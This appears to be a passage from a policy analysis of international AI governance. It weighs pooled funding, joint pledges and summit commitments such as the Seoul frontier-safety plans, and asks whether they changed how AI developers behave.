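The EU's AI gigafactories are the largest example of pooled public money, with up to €10 billion on offer. They depend on a budget, courts and a civil service that European governments have shared for decades and that a new coalition wouldn't have. Even with these institutions, construction hasn't started.

Other sums are much smaller, and most are pledges:

- Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content when the network of institutes launched in 2024. The American share was to come through USAID, a foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled the following year.
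- Canada and Germany have both committed money to LawZero, the clearest case of two trailing governments backing the same safety project. They made separate national commitments, and neither declaration required them.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and several safety organisations pledged €8 million for research on AI and child development alongside a declaration on protecting children, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children*.
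- Astralis and another private funder expect to spend about $10 million on helping middle powers influence AI.

The best example of joint action changing developers' conduct is older. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish plans for managing severe risks. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in the days before or during the Paris summit, so the deadline probably influenced them. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar plans in 2023, and the companies decided for themselves what to promise. The US government also supported the Seoul process, so any effect wasn't due to trailing governments alone.

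Nothing comparable has yet followed the 2026 declarations. On 11 October, the White House ended its block on early testing by Britain's AISI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. That was less than three weeks after the September call, but Britain hadn't signed it. OpenAI's November agreement to give four outside organisations deep access to its models fits both declarations, but no public evidence shows that either led to it.

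The Paris signatories' promise to publish test results in a standard format will be fairly easy to check. If OpenAI and Mistral put comparable results in the shared repository, a government with no testing institute could use those results to choose between the two companies' models.
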